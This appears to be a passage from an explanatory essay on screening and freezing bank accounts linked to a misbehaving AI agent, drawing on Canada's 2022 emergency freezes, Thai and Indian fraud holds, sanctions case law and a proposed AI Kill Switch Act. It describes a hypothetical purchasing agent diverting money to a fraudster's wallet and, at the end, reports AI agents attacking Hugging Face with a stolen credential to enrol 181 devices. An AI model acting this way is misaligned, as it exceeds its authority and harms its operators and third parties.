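Even low error rates can harm many people when companies run checks on a large scale, as the CFPB warned about background screening. Suppose a country has 100 million bank accounts, an agent uses 50 of them, and banks screen every account for signs that software is typing and clicking. Suppose also that this behaviour test catches 95 per cent of the agent's accounts and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others.

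The banks then check the flagged accounts for sudden transfers to new wallets. This payment test keeps 90 per cent of the agent's accounts and 1 per cent of the others.

| Stage | The agent's accounts | Other accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 50 | 99,999,950 | 0.00005% |
| After the behaviour test | About 48 | About 10,000 | About 0.5% |
| After both tests | About 43 | About 100 | About 30% |

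Odds give the same result. The odds that an account belongs to the agent start at about 1 to 2 million. The behaviour test is 9,500 times as likely to flag one of the agent's accounts as it is to flag someone else's (0.95 ÷ 0.0001), so the odds for a flagged account are about 1 to 210. The payment test is 90 times as likely to keep one of the agent's accounts as it is to keep someone else's (0.90 ÷ 0.01), which raises the odds to about 3 to 7.

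With the invented costs used earlier for the importer, a four-hour hold needs at least a 3 per cent chance of fraud, and a freeze of the whole company needs 84 per cent. An account that only the behaviour test flagged would fall below both thresholds, while one that both tests flagged would justify the hold but not the freeze.

A third test as good as the payment test would leave about 38 of the agent's accounts and one belonging to someone else. Precision would be about 97 per cent, but the banks would have missed 12 of the agent's 50 accounts. The agent could keep using those.

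The assumed false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent is also optimistic. To show with reasonable confidence that a test is this accurate, researchers would have to run it on about 30,000 innocent accounts without flagging any, but the behavioural experiments recruited at most a few dozen volunteers. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the behaviour test would flag a million innocent accounts.

### Why the tests must be independent

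The calculation multiplies the two error rates, which is correct only if the tests err independently. The payment test must be no more likely to flag innocent customers whom the behaviour test has flagged than other innocent customers.

Suppose the banks replaced the payment test with a check for missing mouse movements. Many of the 10,000 innocent customers would have triggered the behaviour test because they use a password manager or a screen reader, which would also trigger the new check. If the new check flagged half of them, about 5,000 innocent accounts would remain and precision would be below 1 per cent, even if the check wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of customers in general. Repeating a search for planted signals can likewise flag the same innocent accounts again.

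Even the behaviour and payment tests may not be fully independent, since people who automate their banking may also be keener on cryptocurrency. A bank can check this by measuring the payment test's error rate on innocent customers whom the behaviour test has already flagged. The rate for all customers could be far too low for this group.

### Screening everyone or starting from a credential

The same arithmetic would apply to screening every account for agent-like conduct, with the further difficulty that harmless agents may be common among customers, whereas people on sanctions lists are rare. If 1 per cent of the 100 million accounts had an agent paying ordinary bills, even a detector that recognised agents perfectly would flag a million accounts to find the 50.

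A search that starts from a known credential avoids most of this problem because it looks for one exact value, such as an API key that belongs to one customer, rather than a name that thousands of people can have. If investigators know which wallet received the importer's money, banks can look up the accounts that paid it, which may be five instead of 10,000. The search can still lead to an innocent person if several programs share the credential or somebody has stolen it.

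A shared network address is a weaker but still useful starting point. Suppose one address leads to 60 accounts, three of which the agent uses. The payment test would keep about three of the agent's accounts and, on average, fewer than one of the others, for a precision of about 80 per cent. The test would work less well if the address belonged to the importer's office, where other employees might have good reasons to pay the same new wallet.

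## The record of account freezes: who was wrongly caught, and how they got free

If banks froze every account that both tests flagged among those 100 million, they would lock about 100 innocent people out of their money. Apparently no government has tried such a mass freeze against an AI agent, but several have frozen human suspects' accounts quickly and in groups. Canada did so in 2022 to end a protest. Police and banks in Thailand and India do it to catch stolen money before thieves can move it again, which is closer to the importer's case.

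### Canada's emergency order

In early 2022 protesters against COVID-19 restrictions filled downtown Ottawa with trucks for about three weeks, and others blocked border crossings. On 14 February the government invoked the Emergencies Act for the first time since Parliament passed it in 1988. The Government of Canada's *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022), issued the next day, required financial institutions to stop dealing with any "designated person".

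The order defined a designated person as anyone who took part in a banned protest, directly or indirectly, or who gave participants money, food or fuel. It listed no names, so each institution had to work out which of its customers fitted that description. The duty covered banks, credit unions, insurers, securities dealers, cryptocurrency exchanges and payment companies, according to the Public Order Emergency Commission's *Report of the Public Inquiry into the 2022 Public Order Emergency* (2023). Officials wanted to cut off the protesters' funding and make staying expensive enough that people would go home.

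An order to freeze "any account that an AI agent is using for fraud" would have the same flaw, because it would describe conduct and leave each bank to work out whose it was. At a parliamentary hearing published on openparliament.ca, Michael Hatch, representing Canada's credit unions, asked for more guidance, or even explicit government lists, so that institutions wouldn't have to decide for themselves which activity justified a freeze.

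The police supplied many of the names. They passed on the names of people connected with vehicles in the protest zone, according to evidence reported in Western Standard's *Ottawa man appeals after bank accounts frozen under Emergencies Act*. Someone who had only lent a vehicle to a protester could therefore have come under suspicion. The federal police force said it gave banks information but the banks had to decide what to freeze (RCMP's *Enforcement under the Emergencies Act* (2022)). The police and the bank could each tell a customer who complained that the other was responsible.

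The RCMP's *Law Enforcement Actions under the Economic Emergency Measures Order (Emergencies Act)* gives an interim count of 219 frozen financial products, 56 people and companies whose details the police had disclosed, and 170 Bitcoin addresses the police had shared with exchanges. That is about four products for each disclosed name, though banks could also freeze accounts on their own initiative. The inquiry put the final total at about 280 accounts holding roughly C$8 million. Almost half of that money, C$3.8 million, was in one payment processor's account. Because a payment processor handles money for many people, freezing its account can affect customers who have nothing to do with the matter. The same would be true of the importer's wallet service if it pooled its customers' funds.

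### Who was caught and how they got out

The freezes were short because the government revoked the emergency on 23 February, eight days after the order, and this ended the banks' duty to freeze accounts. Nobody had reviewed the accounts individually and found their owners innocent. A note from the Department of Justice Canada (2022) said only that frozen accounts could now be reactivated, so the timing depended on the bank.

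Hours after the police arrested and released him, Evan Blackman found that he couldn't reach the money in any of his accounts. His bank then told him that they were frozen and why. An MP quoted on openparliament.ca said each institution could decide whether to notify its customers. Optional notice makes little sense for a measure meant to persuade people to leave, since someone who doesn't know why her card has stopped working can't change her behaviour in response.

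Blackman isn't a clear case of mistaken identity. In November 2025 an Ontario court convicted him of mischief and obstructing a peace officer, and ruled that the freeze didn't justify staying the charges. He has appealed. The clearest innocent victims were people who shared an account with a protester. In the 2024 court case described below, Justice Richard Mosley was troubled that a spouse who had never been near the protest could lose the household's grocery money. No one seems to have counted these people, so the error rate of the Canadian freezes is unknown.

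### What the inquiry and the courts decided

Commissioner Paul Rouleau, who led the inquiry, concluded that the government was entitled to invoke the Act and that freezing assets was appropriate. He criticised the lack of a clear way for people to regain access to their assets once they had left the protest.

Two courts disagreed with him about the Act. In January 2024 Mosley ruled that the government had no authority to invoke it. JURIST's *Federal court judge rules government lacked authority to invoke Emergencies Act* (2024) reports that he also treated freezing accounts as a seizure, and found that the freezes and the reporting of customers to the police together breached the constitutional protection against unreasonable search and seizure.

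The Federal Court of Appeal upheld his decision in January 2026, but its summary, *2026 FCA 6* (2026), describes the breach more narrowly. It faults sections 5 and 6 of the order, which made institutions tell the police about property they had "reason to believe" belonged to a designated person, with no warrant or set procedure. The judges accepted that the government had a pressing reason to act, but objected to an improvised system that intruded more than necessary. The law firm Lenczner Slaght (2026) adds that no neutral person approved the searches in advance, customers got no notice, and the court regarded the institutions as acting in effect for the police.

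On the appeal court's reasoning, an order that required every Canadian bank to search for an agent's accounts and report them to the police could be unlawful even if the banks froze nothing. American section 314(a) requests don't need a judge's approval either, but they at least name the suspects.

The rulings may not be final, because the Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the government's appeal and cross-appeals by two civil liberties groups, according to Juno News' *Supreme Court to hear Ottawa’s Emergencies Act appeal*. The government maintains that its measures were targeted, proportional and limited in time (CityNews' *Feds appealing use of Emergencies Act during 'Freedom Convoy' at Supreme Court* (2026)). It has a fair point about time, since eight days is far shorter than most freezes, but "targeted" is harder to accept for an order that named no one. In its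 response to the inquiry, the Government of Canada promised to consult on all 22 recommendations about the Act but wanted to consider the courts' decisions before changing the legal test for an emergency.

### Sellers in Thailand and India

A 2023 Thai emergency decree lets a victim of online fraud report it to her bank by telephone. The bank holds the money for up to 72 hours while she files a police complaint, and the police then have seven days to decide whether the hold should continue. The holds are aimed at mule accounts, which criminals borrow, buy or open in other people's names to receive and pass on stolen money.

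In September 2025 shopkeepers and online sellers complained that the system had frozen their accounts too. Fraudsters had been spending stolen money at real shops or routing it through them, so a seller who delivered an order and received the correct price could end up in the same chain of transfers as the mules. Some shops stopped taking bank transfers and asked for cash. In response, the Bank of Thailand and the police moved to hold only the suspicious sum when the account holder wasn't a suspected mule, and promised faster release. There is apparently no official count of the innocent sellers affected.

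India has a similar system on a larger scale. A victim calls a national helpline or files a report online, and banks follow the money from account to account, placing holds as they go. Police may also order a bank to freeze an account under their general power to seize property connected with a crime. The police are often in a different state from the account holder, so a shopkeeper whose account is frozen may have to persuade officers far away to release his money.

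Indian courts have heard many of these cases. In *Dr Sajeer v. Reserve Bank of India* (2023), the Kerala High Court told banks to limit each freeze to the sum named in the police request, and told the police to state whether they still needed the freeze and for how long. In a later case at the Delhi High Court, Neelkanth Pharma, a pharmaceutical logistics company, had lost access to an account holding about 930 million rupees because of a suspicious credit of 200 rupees. The judge unfroze the account and urged the national government to write a uniform procedure.

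In January 2026 the same court, in a case brought by the jeweller Malabar Gold, called it arbitrary to freeze the account of someone the police neither accused nor suspected. That month India's Home Ministry approved a procedure under which banks must lift a hold after 90 days unless a court has ordered them to keep it. A 90-day limit is better than an indefinite hold, but few small shops could survive that long without their working capital.

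Freezing only the disputed sum also works less well when money passes through several accounts. Suppose a fraudster moves $18,400 through five innocent businesses in turn, each of which supplied something for the money. If every bank freezes that sum, together they hold $92,000 to recover $18,400. The banks need to share a running total of what they have frozen and release the rest once one account holds enough to repay the victim.

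The limit is also unsuitable for a true mule account. If an agent opened an account only to receive stolen money, the agent could still use it to receive the next payment after the bank held one. Banks should therefore reserve the limit for accounts with a history of ordinary business, such as the importer's.

### A freeze at the importer

Suppose a fraudster's $18,400 passed through the importer's account on its way to the wallet, and the bank suspects the importer is part of the scheme. The account holds $150,000. On Friday the importer owes its 40 staff $2,000 each and its suppliers $45,000, for a total of $125,000.

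| What the bank or court freezes | Money the importer can use | What happens on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| The whole account | None | Nobody gets paid |
| The disputed $18,400 | $131,600 | The importer pays everyone |
| The whole account, with an exception for wages and business costs | Whatever the court allows | The importer pays only if the court decides in time |

An employee with little in savings and $1,400 of rent due on Saturday would miss the payment. Her landlord may charge a late fee, and her bank may charge another when a direct payment fails. None of this will appear in the record of the freeze, which lists one company and one account. A supplier whose biggest customer is the importer could fail before the importer's bank finishes its review, and the supplier's staff would lose their wages too.

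Unfreezing an account doesn't undo all of this. The bank may close the importer's account anyway, since a customer who needed a long investigation costs more than she brings in, and another bank may ask why the last one closed her account. Canada's emergency order protected institutions from lawsuits over their compliance, so a customer whose account a bank had wrongly chosen to freeze would have found it hard to recover her costs, even from that bank.

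### Telling the owner why

The importer can't clear itself until it knows what the bank suspects. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, spent years in that position. In October 2001 the United Nations put him on a list of people linked to al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets as a result. He didn't receive the evidence against him. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the freeze on his assets because he hadn't had a chance to answer the case and no court could review it properly.

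The court accepted that the authorities needn't warn anyone before a freeze, since someone who was warned could move the money, but it required them to give reasons at the time or soon afterwards. It left the freeze in place for up to three months so the EU could correct its procedure. The EU then sent Kadi a short summary of reasons and listed him again.

In its second judgment, in 2013, the court ruled that at least one of the reasons given had to be specific and backed by evidence. The EU had supplied no evidence for the allegations that were specific enough to answer. The UN had already removed Kadi from its list in October 2012, after a review by an independent ombudsperson. His freeze had lasted about 11 years.

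The US Treasury froze the funds of an American charity, Al Haramain Islamic Foundation of Oregon, in February 2004 while it investigated possible support for terrorism. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit found that the Treasury had given the charity timely notice of only one of its three reasons for the sanctions. The judges suggested that the Treasury could have protected government secrets by giving the charity an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with security clearance see the classified material. They still upheld the sanctions, because they thought the charity would have lost even with proper notice. So notice mainly helps people who can answer the allegations against them.

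For an AI agent, "we have linked your account to suspicious automated activity" would be a useless reason. The importer could answer something like this:

> On 3 June at 14:02, $18,400 left your account for a wallet opened that day in your company's name. We are holding $18,400 until 14:02 on 6 June. Did your company open this wallet? Does any employee or software have the finance manager's password? Please send us the approval record for this payment.

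The notice reveals little about how the bank detects fraud, and it doesn't mention whether the bank filed a suspicious activity report, since disclosing that would be illegal. The bank should send the notice to more than one person at the company, through a channel the agent can't read.

### A judge before the freeze, or soon after

In February 2006 the Treasury blocked the assets of KindHearts, an Ohio charity, during an investigation. The block had the same effect as a finding that the charity supported terrorism, though the Treasury had made no such finding. In August 2009 a federal judge ruled that the block was a seizure that required probable cause and a judge's approval, and that the charity hadn't received adequate notice or a meaningful chance to respond. The Ninth Circuit reached a similar conclusion about the need for a warrant in Al Haramain's case.

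KindHearts had won in court before it settled with the Treasury in 2011. The Treasury took the charity off its list, but the charity gave its remaining money to other causes and closed.

These limits apply to governments. If the importer's bank freezes the account on its own initiative, under a clause in the account agreement, the American constitutional rules generally don't apply, and the importer has to rely on the contract and on banking regulation. A government can shift decisions to banks in this way without ordering a particular freeze. The Canadian appeal court treated institutions making such decisions as acting for the police, but that case involved an official order. An informal request from an AI provider to a bank would be harder to challenge.

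Britain's account freezing orders build more of the safeguards into one procedure. To get an order, an investigator must show a magistrates' court reasonable grounds to suspect that the money came from crime or is intended for use in crime. The court can hear the application without telling the account holder, and it sets an end date, normally no more than two years away. Anyone the order affects can later ask the court to change or cancel it.

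The court can also let the account holder spend some of the frozen money on living expenses, business costs or lawyers, according to the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2026). This exception would help the importer, because a magistrate could release the payroll without first deciding who had set the agent to work. But the chambers calls the orders acutely disruptive, because they often freeze legitimate income along with suspect money. It adds that the tax authority often uses them early in an investigation, so a court may impose one when investigators still know little.

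British law allows compensation if the state never proves its right to the frozen money, but only in exceptional circumstances. A stronger right to compensation would cost the state more but also give investigators a reason to freeze only what they need. For now, an honest importer would probably bear the cost of a mistaken freeze itself.

### When the bank has the wrong person

The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, has a separate procedure for funds that a bank blocked because of mistaken identity. Any party to the payment can write to OFAC with the bank's name, the amount, the date, a description of the transaction and a copy of an identity document. If OFAC agrees, it tells the bank to return the money. The rule sets no deadline for a decision.

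This would help someone like Sergio Ramirez, whose date of birth was enough to clear him, but not the importer's finance manager, because the login and the wallet application do carry her details. She needs to prove that she didn't use them. The evidence for that is in the AI provider's log and the wallet service's records, and neither the provider nor the service has to answer her.

Unlike OFAC's procedure, one for people wrongly linked to an agent would therefore need to require the bank or a court to ask the other companies for the particular records that could confirm a customer's plausible explanation. The bank or court could ask the provider whether the importer's key was active at 14:02 on 3 June, and the wallet service which device had filled in the form. If the companies didn't answer within a few days, that shouldn't count against the customer.

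### Can anyone block software that runs itself?

All these cases rest on the assumption that a frozen asset belongs to somebody. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* tested that assumption on Tornado Cash, a mixing service like Bitcoin Fog that runs on Ethereum. Tornado Cash uses smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain that carry out transactions automatically. In 2020 its developers gave up the power to change some of these programs, and nobody has been able to alter or remove them since.

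The Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022 because North Korean hackers and others had laundered money through it. Six users sued, with funding from Coinbase. The law at issue, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, lets the government block property in which a foreign person or country has an interest. The users argued that Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs were nobody's property. The Treasury replied that the law defines property very broadly and that the people behind Tornado Cash profited from the programs.

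In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, sided with the users. The judges reasoned that property has to be something a person can own, and that an owner can keep others out. They concluded that the program wasn't property, because it runs on thousands of computers, its own authors can't switch it off, and nobody can stop a stranger from using it. The judges acknowledged that criminals would benefit and said that Congress would have to change the law. In March 2025 the Treasury took Tornado Cash off its list, and in April a district judge set aside the original decision and barred the Treasury from enforcing it.

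The ruling leaves ways to act against AI agents. An agent on a hosted model depends on a provider that can shut it down, and the importer can withdraw the agent's permissions. The money in the agent's wallet also remains property, no matter who or what can spend it. The court did not rule on smart contracts that someone can still change. Since the 1977 Act concerns foreign interests, it wouldn't be the obvious law to use against an American company's purchasing agent.

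The ruling matters for an agent that keeps its money in its own unchangeable program. A court could declare the money frozen, but the program would still carry out transfers. The court would have to direct its order to someone able to block the money, such as the issuer of a stablecoin or the exchange where the money arrives. People who build such programs can also be prosecuted. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on the charges of money laundering and sanctions violations.

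### Does the record support freezing first?

The case for freezing first is that if a bank waits even a day for a judge's approval, the account may already be empty. An agent could empty it sooner by preparing the transfers in advance. The FBI got banks to freeze more than half of the money in the cases it pursued, which also depended on the banks acting before any court had decided who was guilty. And an honest customer can get her money back after a mistaken hold, which a fraud victim often can't do after a theft.

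Those who want a review before any freeze reply that temporary freezes tend to last. The people who ordered the freeze don't suffer while it continues, and officials are more likely to be criticized for releasing a guilty person's money than for holding an innocent person's. An innocent customer also has to find and pay a lawyer while she can't reach her savings.

The record supports the need for speed in ordinary fraud, but much less so in the Canadian protest, which had lasted for weeks and whose money was already before the courts. On 10 February 2022 an Ontario court froze donations that protesters had raised through the website GiveSendGo. On 17 February another Ontario judge, in a lawsuit by people who lived and worked in Ottawa, froze some organisers' bank accounts and cryptocurrency until the court could hear the case. Both judges acted against named people, without warning them,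 and within the same fortnight as the emergency order. Courts couldn't have dealt with hundreds of accounts as quickly, but these cases show that a judge can sometimes review a freeze without much delay.

The second order also faced the problem that some wallets have no custodian. The company behind Nunchuk, a wallet program that leaves the keys with its users, told the court that it couldn't freeze their money because it never held it. A faster or more careful order wouldn't have given the company that ability.

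The worst harm in the other cases came later. A Thai seller could probably have endured a three-day hold on one payment, but the trouble began when the hold covered the whole account or nobody could say how to end it. KindHearts waited three and a half years for a court to rule in its favour, and Kadi waited almost seven. A hearing in the first week would have helped both far more than one in the first hour.

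A bank should be able to freeze money within minutes, but only the disputed sum, and the freeze should expire within days unless an independent decision-maker renews it. Thailand's decree already had a similar time limit, and sellers still got into trouble, so somebody needs to enforce the deadline. Banks would be less likely to miss it if their software released the money automatically than if staff had to remember to review the file.

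It is better for a judge to review an order before it takes effect when waiting would do little harm. If the importer's $18,400 is already on hold, the remaining $131,600 is unlikely to disappear while a judge reads the evidence, especially once the bank has cancelled the password that the agent used. Review should also come first when the order would require every bank to search for a suspect's other accounts, since the banks can preserve their records while a judge considers it.

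### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced on 23 July, is the American bill that comes closest to an emergency power over AI agents. It would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models or suspend access to them, but it doesn't cover the agents' money. It would apply to models trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) listed the bill as under deliberation in August.

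The draft bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face told the public about the break-in. The break-in may have sped the bill up, but the date casts doubt on Thubron's claim, in *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face*, that it prompted the bill.

After a "covered incident", the bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to take steps such as slowing the model, shutting it down, or suspending an account, a user or a "use pattern". Suspending a use pattern could be the riskiest of these for innocent customers, since many people may use the model the same way the suspect does.

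Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. They also include any case in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, with no minimum loss. A purchasing agent that paid a fraudster might fit, but the order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and a Secretary would have little reason to intervene over $18,400.

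Under the bill, the AI company would have to notify affected users as far as practicable, and it would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. These deadlines are much shorter than those Kadi or KindHearts faced, but only the company could use this process. If the Secretary had the importer's API account suspended by mistake, all six of its agents would stop, and the importer would have no right under the bill to challenge the order or claim compensation. It would have to rely on the company being willing to dispute the order with the government for one small customer.

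Giving users the same right to ask for reconsideration would be a modest change. The bill would also need to require that the notice to users include reasons, because it only has to tell them about the order and how it might affect them.

The bill doesn't let the Secretary freeze a bank account or wallet, or cancel a password that an agent has stolen. Britain's July 2026 consultation on payment rules for AI agents is about consent and liability, so it doesn't address these powers either. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they used a stolen credential to enrol 181 devices in Hugging Face's internal network, according to Thubron. A shutdown order would have stopped the agents, but Hugging Face would still have had to find and remove all 181 devices.
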